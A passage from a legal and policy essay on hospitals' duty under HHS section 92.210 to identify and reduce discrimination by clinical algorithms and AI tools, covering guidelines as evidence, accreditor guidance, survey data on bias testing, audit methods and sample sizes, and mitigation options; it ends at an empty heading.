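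The alternative can also do harm. Under the old treatment thresholds, the new heart equations would have taken many patients off preventive drugs, so a hospital that waited for new thresholds was not obviously careless. A "workable" alternative has to be better on balance, counting its costs and side effects. If replacing a tool would do more harm than good, the hospital may still be able to use it more carefully, for example by confirming a doubtful pulse oximeter reading with a blood test.

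Published advice may go unread. Stewart and Peck cite a 2014 estimate that more than 350 bodies had issued nearly 3,000 practice guidelines, more than any clinic can keep up with. Whether a hospital is treated as having notice of advice must therefore depend on who issued it. A hospital might reasonably miss a journal article, but it can hardly claim to have missed a document from its own accreditor or regulator.

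The fourth premise is the weakest. Hall points out that guidelines often describe ideal care instead of the minimum, and that doctors can often treat the same condition in several reasonable ways. Someone who ignores a guideline may therefore be competent. The best reply is to weaken the premise to require only that a reasonable user either change the practice or have a sound reason for keeping it. English judges apply a similar test when they check whether an expert's opinion has a logical basis. A hospital without an audit might meet this weaker standard if it had considered one and decided that the money would protect patients better elsewhere, but not if it had never considered one.

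Finally, a private society cannot legislate, and Stewart and Peck object to letting the medical profession set its own legal standards. Under Premise 5, however, the society only supplies evidence, and a court or regulator still decides whether there was a breach. A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that if voluntary advice tends to become a duty, the bodies that write it have a reason to keep it vague. The main American guidance on auditing AI is vague in several places.

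### Guidelines in the courtroom

A guideline usually reaches a jury through an expert witness. Because its writers are not in court for cross-examination, the guideline is hearsay, which courts normally exclude. An exception for "learned treatises" lets an expert rely on it if an expert or the judge accepts it as a reliable authority. Under the federal version, a lawyer may read passages from the guideline aloud, but the jury does not get the document as an exhibit. Either the doctor or the patient can use a guideline this way to argue about whether the doctor met the standard of care (Mackey and Liang, 2011).

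The evidence on how often this happens is old. *Clinical pathways get mixed results in court* (1997) describes a study of 259 malpractice insurance claims, of which only 17 involved practice guidelines. Lawyers used the guideline against the defendant in 12 of the 17 and for the defendant in four, and the researchers could not classify the last one. In a companion survey, 54% of malpractice lawyers said they had used national guidelines as evidence against defendants. These figures suggest that guidelines played a part in a small minority of claims and were used mostly in patients' favor, but they don't show who won, and there are far more guidelines now than in the 1990s.

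The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement makes it easier for a doctor to defend a case with a guideline than for a patient to win one with it. Hall illustrates the rule with a woman at ordinary risk of breast cancer whose doctor tells her that she does not need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has advanced cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, recommends a mammogram every two years for women like her. Under the restatement, the doctor can get the case to a jury with that guideline alone, without hiring an expert on the standard of care. If the patient relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice in favour of annual mammograms, she loses, because one guideline does not show that every competent doctor would have followed it.

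Stewart and Peck think this asymmetry is unfair, and they say that no court has treated guidelines as the standard of care. Hall replies that the rule makes a guideline sufficient but not conclusive evidence for the defence, and he points to *Arpin v. United States*. The trial judge, relying on one expert's testimony, had found that a supervising doctor must personally examine every patient whom a trainee has already examined. The appeals court rejected that finding because Medicare's payment rules did not require a routine second examination. It upheld the verdict of negligence on another ground, which is why Stewart and Peck call the discussion a passing comment. Hall's reading seems right, but one appeals court's reasoning is weak support for a national rule.

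*Arpin* matters for AI because rules that Medicare wrote to decide whom to pay, not to define good medicine, still affected what a court thought a careful doctor must do. A hospital accused of neglecting an audit could similarly point to guidance it had followed, even if that guidance had another purpose. A patient would have a harder time because she would still need an expert witness, though the expert could cite published recommendations. Even then, Aaron and colleagues warn in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that many courts will for now continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice.

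### Routes outside the courtroom

Most hospitals will feel professional consensus through the bodies that inspect and pay them long before a jury hears about it. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal "conditions of participation", a set of minimum rules on matters such as staffing and patient safety. It can show that it meets them through accreditation by an approved private body. The largest is the Joint Commission, which announced in 2025 that its AI partnership would promote good practice in more than 80% of American health care organisations. When the Joint Commission adds a requirement to its accreditation standards, a hospital that ignores it puts its income at risk. (The hospital could ask a state agency to inspect it instead, so the pressure is strong but not absolute.)

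Insurance can turn consensus into law more directly. Hall notes that federal law requires health insurers to follow the Preventive Services Task Force's leading recommendations, so a panel of clinicians can in effect decide what insurers must cover. Congress has given no such status to any recommendation on auditing AI. Malpractice insurers could ask hospitals about audits before setting premiums, which would create a private duty without any new law.

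A contract can also create the duty, and it can bind vendors, whom section 92.210 often misses. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) offers hospitals sample contract clauses and a long list of questions for AI vendors. A large hospital system can insist on such terms. But a slide deck posted by CHCANYS, New York's association of community health centres, lists weak negotiating power with vendors among the problems of small centres, so contracts work least well for the organisations that most need a vendor's help.

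The last route is for a regulator to name a practice, as OCR did with the race-adjusted kidney equation. Naming the practice settles most arguments about notice. OCR has not named the use of unaudited AI, and it only suggested audits in its January 2025 letter.

### What the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommended

In September 2025, four months after the two duties of effort took effect, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, an eight-page guidance document. It is the most important attempt to state a consensus on auditing. The coalition is a non-profit founded by clinicians, and its members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

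The guidance has seven elements: policies and governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It covers AI used for administration, including scheduling and billing, which OCR mostly left out of its rule, but it does not address paper flowcharts, which OCR included.

The recommended work on bias starts before purchase. A hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias and in which populations, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should then check for bias, alone or with the vendor, when it validates the tool on local data, and again once the tool is in use. How often it checks depends on how close the tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go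 wrong if it performs badly. Vendors should also tell the hospital about updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check.

This goes well beyond the text of section 92.210(b), which a hospital could arguably satisfy by listing inputs. The hospital in the opening case would have had to compare the risk model's results across groups of its own patients, which would have given it a fair chance of noticing that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score.

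However, the wording is soft. The phrase "when possible" appears three times in the element on bias alone, and the instruction to monitor and audit tools ends with "when appropriate". The guidance also suggests that hospitals reserve a right to audit their vendors, but only to check that vendors handle data properly, which would not help a hospital examine the model.

In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, which the medical journal *JAMA* published online in December 2025, the lawyers Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen expect the guidance to affect liability, even though the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation and a hospital could ignore it without losing any income. Courts ask what reasonable care requires, and guidance from reputable organisations partly informs the answer. The lawyers predict that a doctor sued over an AI error could use the guidance to argue that checking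 the tool was the hospital's job. A hospital that could not afford the recommended work would then be in a difficult position, though they think a court might take its limited resources into account.

Their summary table also shows how advice can become stricter as people repeat it. The table turns "Regularly monitor and audit", qualified by "when appropriate", into "Perform regular bias audits". An expert witness who relied on the table would describe a firmer consensus than the two organisations recorded.

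#### What has followed

On 27 May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released eight "playbooks" with more detailed instructions, developed with more than 100 health care organisations. It describes their contents as "essential baseline controls". That wording could matter in court, because Hall's objection that guidelines often describe an ideal is harder to make against controls presented as a baseline. The coalition qualifies this by telling each organisation to interpret the controls in its own context.

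A few days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Because the certification applies to the organisation rather than its tools, a certified hospital may still use a biased model. Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

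Two Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that they had deliberately kept the requirements loose. A certified organisation needs some kind of registry of its AI products and must be able to identify risks such as bias, but it decides how to do both. An early draft was more specific about who should sit on the governing committee. The Joint Commission dropped this after considering tiny hospitals where, one executive said, the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. This flexibility is sensible for a programme that wants small hospitals to join, but it makes a certificate weak evidence of how hard an organisation looked for bias.

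Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Specialist societies are also promoting oversight of AI. In November 2025 the American Heart Association published an advisory on monitoring AI. *Top Things to Know* (St. Laurent, 2025) summarises the association's view that current evaluation is "inconsistent and often insufficient" and that tools need monitoring over time. On 2 December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It starts with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

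The organisations still agree only on process, namely that hospitals should look for bias and keep looking. None of the documents gives a figure for how large a difference between groups is too large or how many patients a check should include.

### What hospitals do now

The newest published figures on hospital practice come from a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked their models.

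| Hospitals that use predictive AI | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after deployment | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

In 2024, 82% of hospitals tested at least some models for accuracy, 74% tested some for bias, and 79% evaluated some after deployment. These headline results are the sums of the middle columns for that year, with a little rounding.

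The share of hospitals that said they tested any of their models for bias barely changed between 2023 and 2024, from 73% to 74%, but the share that tested all or most of them rose from 44% to 57%. Palmieri and colleagues also quote an earlier study of the 2023 survey, in which 44% of hospitals had tested their models for bias on their own data. That 44% is also the table's 2023 share for all or most models, so comparing it with the 74% for 2024 would make the improvement look much larger than it was.

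About 5% of hospitals said they tested no models for bias, while 21% did not know. The "don't know" answers are more worrying than they look because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person cannot say whether anyone has checked the models for bias, the hospital would struggle to show OCR that it had made reasonable efforts, even if a colleague had run a test.

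The true level of testing is probably lower than the table suggests. Hospitals reported their own conduct, and only 51% of those contacted replied. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and region, but weighting cannot correct for careless hospitals being less willing to respond. A hospital that ran a single comparison on last year's records also counts the same as one with a standing testing programme. The fastest-growing uses of AI were billing and scheduling, which mostly fall outside section 92.210, so a hospital that tests "most" of its models might be leaving out the clinical ones.

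All the figures predate both the legal duties and the 2025 guidance, so they cannot show whether either has had any effect. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included questions on AI in its 2026 survey too, and the answers should give the first real indication.

### Whether custom or the recommendations should set the duty

If custom set the standard, a hospital in 2024 could have defended itself by noting that more than four in ten hospitals using predictive AI did not report testing most of their models for bias. That defence would be even weaker than the tug owner's in *The T. J. Hooper*, because reported bias testing is far more common among hospitals than radios were among tug lines.

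The restatement's test for medical cases gives the recommendations more weight than the survey. The standard is what similar providers regard as competent, while the survey measured what hospitals do. Many hospitals that skip the checks may well think they ought to do them. Guidance from the main accreditor, which consulted its hospitals before writing it, is better evidence of what the profession regards as competent.

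The guidance mixes essential steps with optional ones, which is a reason not to adopt it as it stands as the legal duty. It lists "developing an AI dashboard" alongside regular testing, but keeping results in a spreadsheet should not count as carelessness. The guidance is also the kind of document that Rosoff thinks courts may treat with more caution. The two organisations built it from meetings, a survey of accredited hospitals, academic research and earlier frameworks, and present it as an initial, high-level document. It cites no trial showing that hospitals which follow it harm fewer patients.

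The guidance's authorship is also a problem. Palmieri and colleagues report a concern that the coalition, which has many industry members, could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. The Trump administration opposes the coalition's plan for private laboratories that would vet algorithms. The guidance mostly creates work for hospitals, so it does not look like the self-serving documents in *Adams*, but it creates little work for vendors. A patient's lawyer could fairly ask whether a body with fewer vendors would have required them to publish their test results.

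Custom is still useful evidence of how burdensome auditing is. Commenters on the original rule said that auditing every algorithm was infeasible, but in 2024 more than half of the responding hospitals with predictive AI reported testing most of their models for bias. A hospital with similar size and means to those hospitals can no longer say that the work is impossible. So the recommendations should determine what kinds of checks a reasonable hospital considers, and current practice should help show which ones hospitals can manage. Neither should excuse a hospital that has seen a specific warning about a tool it uses.

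Such warnings should become more common. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The hospitals' own trade association has also conceded the general risk. In comments quoted by ASHE, its society for health care engineers, the association named model bias and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) as challenges that existing frameworks for medical devices do not fully cover.

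### Whether the kidney equation is a fair comparison

The race adjustment was a number in a published formula, so anyone who could read the formula could work out its effect on a patient near the transplant threshold without examining medical records. A model's uneven errors appear only when someone compares its predictions with what happened to patients in each group.

Even then, the answer may be unclear. Suppose a model misses 20% of serious cases among a hospital's white patients and 15 of 50 (30%) among its Black patients. With so few cases, the true miss rate for Black patients could plausibly be between about 17% and 43%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model is worse for them. With 500 cases and the same 30% miss rate, the range would shrink to about 26% to 34%, which would be strong evidence that the model is worse for Black patients. The kidney equation did not pose this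 problem, because its effect on any given patient was certain.

In *What the eGFR race correction teaches us about AI* (2026), the health care executive Hauben observes that the error in the kidney formula took about twenty years to correct even though anyone could read the formula, and asks how long it will take to correct an error that nobody can see. He overstates the case in places. He writes that nobody ever identified or compensated the affected patients, but the transplant network restored waiting time to more than 21,000 of them. He also says that today's models cannot be inspected as the formula could. That is true of their internal workings, but a hospital can measure a model's errors without understanding them. Chicago Booth's free *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) was written to teach health care organisations how to define, measure and reduce racial bias in algorithms already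 in use.

The two cases differ most clearly in how specific the notice is. By late 2021, hospitals knew which formula was a problem and which to use instead. The consensus on AI gives them only general notice that some models treat some groups worse. That is enough to support a duty to check for such disparities, but not a duty to change a particular model until somebody has measured that model's errors. Compliance is also harder to judge, because a hospital either uses the race-adjusted equation or does not, while an audit can range from an afternoon's work to the work of a permanent department.

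The case for a duty is stronger for auditing, though, than it was for removing race from the lung and heart equations. Changing those equations moved some patients towards treatment and others away from it, which gave doctors a good reason to hesitate. Measuring a model's errors changes nobody's care, so the objections are mostly about cost, privacy and fear of how lawyers might use the results.

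The other difference is who can find the problem. Doctors and even students could challenge the kidney equation because the formula and the studies behind it were public. Outsiders usually cannot challenge a commercial model this way because they have neither its predictions nor the patients' records. The hospital has both, and if it does not audit the model, specialists may never get the evidence they would need to agree that the model is harmful.

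## What counts as reasonable efforts to identify

To find out whether its tools discriminate, a hospital has to know which tools it uses, which of them take race or another protected trait as an input, and which work worse for some groups of patients. Paragraph (b) of section 92.210 requires reasonable efforts only to identify the tools that take such inputs. In practice, the hospital also has to keep a list of its tools, because it can't check the inputs of a tool it doesn't know it uses. But it could do all of this without learning how well any of its tools work for different groups of patients.

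### Why OCR stopped at inputs

In the Federal Register preamble, OCR explained that it left out indirect measures because there are too many of them. That is roughly right, since almost everything in a medical record is correlated with some protected trait. A home address is correlated with race, a preferred language with national origin, and a list of medicines with age and disability. A duty to find every tool with an indirect measure would have covered nearly every tool, so it would not have helped hospitals decide where to look first.

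OCR also seems to have expected the review to be quick. La Cava and colleagues report that OCR's cost estimates allow one hour to review all of an organisation's tools for discrimination. They think this is too low by some orders of magnitude, since experts took ten months to review the kidney equation alone. That comparison is a little unfair, because the kidney task force had to recommend a replacement for the whole country, while a hospital only has to notice the race term. Still, an hour is hardly enough for a large hospital to list its tools.

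Under the preamble, a hospital should do more when there is a warning sign. It does not have to obtain a developer's training data, but it should consult public sources or ask the developer if it has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected trait, or "otherwise knows or should know" that the tool could discriminate. The second condition can apply even if the tool does not use a protected trait as an input, so a published warning about a proxy would be enough. This warning-sign test resembles the "red flag" in *Gates v. Jensen*, although it appears only in OCR's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself.

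Paragraph (b) of the regulation requires efforts to identify uses of tools with protected inputs, while the January 2025 letter from HHS refers to identifying the "risk of discrimination" when tools have such inputs. Under the letter's wording, a hospital that finds a race term must also try to find out what the term does. That is sensible, because the hospital could hardly reduce the risk under paragraph (c) without knowing this. Neither version requires a search for bias in tools without protected inputs.

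### What each search method can find

An inventory is the obvious place to start among the search methods that OCR suggested. Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* summarises a four-step method in which an organisation lists all its algorithms, screens them for bias, retrains or suspends the biased ones, and sets up structures to prevent new bias. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, set out to count the race-adjusted algorithms in its electronic record system, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. Searching a record system finds formulas built into the software but misses a triage flowchart in a ring binder or a calculator that a doctor opens on her phone, both of which the rule can cover.

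Asking people which tools they use helps, but not everyone replies. In 2021 a federal research agency emailed about 170,000 professionals and organisations to ask about clinical algorithms, including which ones were in use. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 responses, which named only 18 algorithms. Most recipients had no particular reason to answer, so the responses do not measure what recipients knew. A hospital can at least require its department heads to reply.

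Much of the work of identifying published formulas has already been done. OCR's 2022 proposal named types of tools that may discriminate by race, including ones for heart failure, kidney stones, cancer survival and fractures. *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity* (Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed source, a free public database compiled from medical websites, research articles and drug labels.

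| Listed in the database | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Risk calculators that use race or ethnicity | 42 |
| Laboratory tests with different normal ranges | 5 |
| Treatment recommendations | 1 |
| Medicines with guidelines that vary by race or ethnicity | 15 |
| Devices that perform differently by skin colour or hair | 5 |

Makers had already removed race from seven of the 48 calculators and tests in the first three rows, including the childbirth calculator and a lung function calculator, so a hospital has to check which version it runs. OCR cited an earlier edition of the database in its preamble, so a hospital that uses a listed tool would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the race term.

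The database covers only race and ethnicity, but the rule covers four other grounds as well. Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026), in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, reviewed all 602 tools on MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, and found that 112 of them used sex or gender. Fewer than half of those came with any text justifying it, and developers had updated only five. Visweswaran and colleagues also excluded AI software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device from the database, because almost none of these products have public data showing whether race is an input. So the database is most useful for old formulas that anyone can read, and least useful for the products hospitals are now buying.

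For commercial models, a hospital usually has to ask the vendor which inputs the model uses (a later section covers what vendors must disclose). The HHS letter suggests that purchasing staff ask this before buying, and that a hospital might prefer vendors who answer. An honest answer may be enough for paragraph (b), but a list of 200 variables that omits race can still include several proxies for it.

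If the vendor will not answer, the letter suggests that staff enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded race, and see whether the result changes. For the 50-year-old man in the kidney example, the old equation's result would rise from 19.9 to 23.1. Staff can run this test without knowing how the tool works or what later happened to patients, but they need to try a range of test patients. In the old heart equations, being Black raised the estimated risk for the 55-year-old man in the earlier example and lowered it for the 65-year-old. At some age in between, the result is the same for either recorded race, and a tester who tried only that age would wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

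Changing one input can show only the effect of that input, not whether the tool is right about anyone or whether the other inputs act as proxies.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied the real algorithm that the opening example resembles, using data from a large academic hospital. They had the scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's claims from one year to predict the cost of their care the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a care management programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

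Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

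An input check would not have found this. The algorithm used age and sex, so paragraph (b) would cover it, but a hospital that followed up those two traits would have been checking the wrong ones. The hospital also could not have tested the algorithm by changing a patient's race, because there was no race field.

Even a check of the model's accuracy for each race could have missed the problem. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 for the median score. The vendor could have run that check and truthfully reported that its model passed. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with illness instead of cost.

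They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, to predict total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. All three predicted reasonably well. But among the patients each model ranked highest, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital could therefore learn a lot by asking a vendor what its model predicts. The vendor questions in OCR's letter are about inputs and leave this out. Adding it is probably the easiest improvement a hospital could make to OCR's list.

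Waiting for doctors to notice the bias would not have worked well either. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level. The doctors could see patients' records, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

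OCR's Federal Register preamble cites the study and mentions algorithms that use past spending to predict need among commenters' concerns. A hospital that still ranks patients by predicted cost has had public notice since 2019, so OCR could reasonably say that the hospital "should know" of the risk. Before the study came out, only an audit would have found the bias.

### The pulse oximeter

The input test is harder to apply to pulse oximeters, because they have no patient data to list. Visweswaran and colleagues think such devices perform worse on darker skin most likely because makers did not calibrate them on diverse enough populations. One study cited in the Federal Register preamble found that oximeters more often overestimated oxygen levels in patients from minority groups, and that this delayed recognition that Black patients with COVID-19 needed treatment.

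Skin colour is at most an indirect measure of race. OCR's advice to be careful with known indirect measures therefore justifies the oximeter's place in its letter better than treating skin colour as a "factor" that measures race. By 2024 medical journals, the FDA and the news media had all covered the oximeter's flaw, so a hospital only had to keep up with published information to learn of it.

A hospital could check its own oximeters by comparing their readings with arterial blood samples taken at about the same time and seeing whether the gap differs by race. Public data are a weak substitute. *Ethnic disparities in publicly-available pulse oximetry databases* used only the four databases that clearly recorded ethnicity, and found that white, Black and Asian patients made up significantly different shares of them.

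The methods would have done quite differently on the three tools.

| Search method | Old kidney equation | Cost-predicting algorithm | Pulse oximeter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read published research | Finds the problem | Finds it, since 2019 | Finds it |
| Ask for the list of inputs | Finds the race term | Finds only age and sex | Finds nothing |
| Change the patient's recorded race | Shows the effect | Impossible | Impossible |
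| Compare results with reality, by race | May miss it | Finds it if compared with illness | Finds it |

The kidney equation may pass the last check because its race term improved accuracy on average. Reading the formula was a better way to find its problem than auditing its accuracy, so an input check is still worthwhile in a hospital that also runs audits.

Researchers already audit tools for differences in performance across traits that the tools do not use as inputs. *Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* compares the performance of three calculators by sex and race, although two of them use neither. A hospital needs enough patients in each group to make the same comparison.

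### How many patients an audit needs

Statistical power is the chance that a check will detect a difference that really exists. A small check has low power, so it can easily miss a large difference. Suppose an outcome occurs in a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, in which case the number of patients they need in each group is roughly

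$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 comes from those two choices, and stricter ones make it larger. The formula gives about 36 patients per group for detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 50%, and about 385 for 40% and 50%. The second check needs more than ten times as many patients, mainly because the gap is a third as wide and the formula squares it.

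La Cava and colleagues tested whether real hospital data included enough patients to detect differences between groups. They took 198,823 emergency department admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, and sorted them into 270 groups by sex, race, age and preferred language, which they used as a proxy for national origin. They calculated that detecting a difference between 20% and 50% required at least 175 admissions per group. Every group defined by a single trait was large enough, but only about 65% of the groups defined by all four traits were. For a difference between 40% and 50%, only 20% of the four-trait groups were large enough.

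Their figure of 175 is almost five times what the formula gives with the usual settings, so they must have set a stricter standard. A stricter standard makes sense because a hospital that ran 270 separate checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, could expect 13 or 14 false alarms even if its tool treated everyone alike. At the standard implied by 175, detecting the smaller difference would take roughly 1,900 admissions per group.

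These calculations also understate how many patients some audits need, because they concern how often an outcome occurs, not how often a tool gets it wrong. A hospital comparing missed cases between groups can use only the patients who turned out to have the condition. If 20% of patients in each group have it, finding 175 cases per group takes 875 patients per group.

The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of traits. La Cava and colleagues write that six protected traits with two options each would give 720 potential subpopulations. The correct figure seems to be 728. Each trait can take either value or be ignored, which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations, minus the one that ignores every trait. Their 720 may be a slip, since it equals 6!, the number of ways to order six things. The difference does not affect their argument, and the real number is much larger because race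 and age have more than two categories.

A duty of reasonable effort should not require hospitals to check hundreds of small groups, because no hospital can do that reliably, but it should still require them to check the large ones. The Boston data could support comparisons by race, sex, age or language alone, and by many combinations of these. A hospital with too few patients for a firm answer can still report the range of plausible differences, instead of recording that it found no bias.

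### Which tools to audit first

The input test is a poor way to choose which tools to audit because it misses race-related problems like the one in the cost-predicting algorithm and includes a great many tools only because they use age.

La Cava and colleagues propose starting with tools that affect outcomes already known to differ between groups. When an outcome is more common in one group, a model's errors usually differ between groups too, regardless of which inputs it uses (the next section covers the conflict this creates between measures of fairness). They cite AI models for reading chest X-rays that performed worse for underserved patients even though the models didn't use protected traits. Their proposal would give high priority to a model that predicts prostate cancer, because survival differs by race.

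They acknowledge that it is difficult to decide what counts as a known disparity, and suggest building on the federal government's regular reports on health care disparities. But disparities are so widespread in American medicine that this criterion might select most of a hospital's tools. The hospital would then have to rank them in some other way, perhaps by the number of patients affected and the harm a mistake could do. The proposal also favours problems that have already been studied, so a group that researchers have neglected would tend to stay neglected.

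Another difficulty is choosing which outcome to look at. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. A hospital that looked only at spending would have seen no sign that it was spending too little on Black patients. The shortfall appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The proposal would have given this algorithm top priority only if the hospital had thought of it as a tool for finding sick people.

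Some bias is also unrelated to differences in outcomes. An oximeter that reads too high on dark skin would do so even if low oxygen were equally common in every group. For devices, it makes more sense to start with how they take measurements and who the maker tested them on.

Even with these problems, the proposal is a better guide to spending a limited audit budget than the input test. A hospital can use both, since listing inputs takes much less work than an audit. It could check the inputs of every tool, look up published warnings, ask vendors what their models predict, and save full audits for tools that combine a serious decision with a known disparity or a specific warning. Paragraph (b) does not require all of this, but the ban in paragraph (a) also applies to tools without protected inputs, so a hospital still has reason to look further.

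### Language models

General-purpose language models, which can summarise records or answer a doctor's questions, take whatever text someone gives them rather than a fixed list of inputs. If a doctor pastes in a note about a 72-year-old Black woman, the model receives her age, race and sex, although its vendor could truthfully say the product has no field for race.

The regulation covers input "variables or factors", which seems broad enough to include traits mentioned in a note. Nearly every clinical note gives the patient's age and sex, so it is safest to assume that paragraph (b) covers any language model that reads such notes to support clinical decisions. But if all these models meet the input test, the test doesn't help to tell the riskier uses from the safer ones. OCR's letter recommends a federal guide to the risks of generative AI, but none of the letter's examples involves a language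 model.

A hospital would do better to list each use of a model in its inventory than to list the product once, since paragraph (b) refers to "uses" of tools. One model might summarise records in one department, draft replies to patients in another and suggest diagnoses in a third, with different risks in each. Doctors may also consult chatbots that the hospital never bought, and it is unclear when that counts as the hospital's own use.

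The test of changing one input works fairly well here. Staff can copy a note, change only the patient's race, and compare the model's recommendations. This avoids much of the sample-size problem, because the hospital can use the same note for both groups instead of finding hundreds of real patients from each. The hospital also needs to run unchanged notes twice, because a language model can give different answers to identical text.

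Suppose a hospital tries this with 500 notes, and the recommendation changes in 5% of them even with the notes unaltered. If it changes in 6% when staff alter the patient's race, the test has found little evidence that race matters. If it changes in 15%, race is almost certainly affecting the answers. The hospital should then look at the direction of the changes, since a model that mostly withdraws scans from Black patients is more worrying than one whose changes go in both directions.

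A clean result would still leave a lot unchecked. A name, a neighbourhood or a request for an interpreter can suggest a patient's race or national origin even after staff have deleted every direct mention. If changing a patient's age or sex changes the answer, the difference may be medically correct, so someone with clinical training has to judge it. The duty to identify is ongoing, so the hospital would have to repeat the test if the vendor updated the model. If the hospital asked a language model to rank patients for care management and the model relied on their past spending, changing "Black" to "white" might not change the ranking.

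## What counts as reasonable efforts to mitigate

Suppose the hospital in the opening case has audited its risk model and found that Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score. Paragraph (c) then requires it to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital could email its doctors a warning, buy a different model, or do something in between. OCR does not prescribe any of these.

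### The possible responses

The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of how much they change the tool's influence on care.

| Response | What the hospital would do | On OCR's 2025 list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn and train staff | Tell doctors that the model scores Black patients too low | Yes |
| Human review | Let doctors add patients the model passed over | Yes |
| Monitoring | Track illness and enrolment by race | Yes |
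| Change the threshold | Lower the score a patient needs to qualify | No |
| Retrain | Refit the model to predict illness instead of cost | No |
| Replace | Buy a model that predicts illness | Only for the kidney equation |
| Withdraw | Stop using scores to pick patients | No |

OCR's list in the January 2025 HHS letter has eight measures, including written policies, registries of tools, reviews of past decisions, and telling patients about risky tools. None of the eight changes the tool itself, probably because OCR, according to the letter, regulates how providers use tools, while other agencies regulate the tools. Many hospitals also cannot retrain a model they bought. Stronger options appear in a footnote to the preamble in the Federal Register (2024), where OCR quotes a federal standards agency's list that includes recalibration and "removal of the system".

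Warnings and training are a reasonable response to the pulse oximeter's flaw, because a hospital cannot fix the device itself. OCR suggests teaching staff about the flaw, requiring them to consider other signs of breathing trouble, and auditing whether they do. A warning would work less well for the risk model, because a doctor who knows that a score is too low still has to guess by how much.

Human review has a similar weakness. Doctors' review corrected only a small part of the cost-predicting algorithm's bias. Employers can also undermine review by pressuring clinicians to follow a tool against their own judgement. One professional association asked OCR to consider whether a hospital does this, and OCR agreed.

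Monitoring does not protect anyone by itself, but without it a hospital cannot tell whether its other measures work. Reviewing past decisions can do more, because it can repair harm a tool has already done. The transplant network conducted such a review when it corrected waiting times.

Withdrawing a tool is the strongest response but not always the safest, since doctors may treat the same patients worse without it. OCR wrote that the rule does not seek to prevent the use of these tools entirely. When OCR investigated complaints about triage plans during the COVID-19 pandemic, six states revised theirs.

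### Evidence on what works

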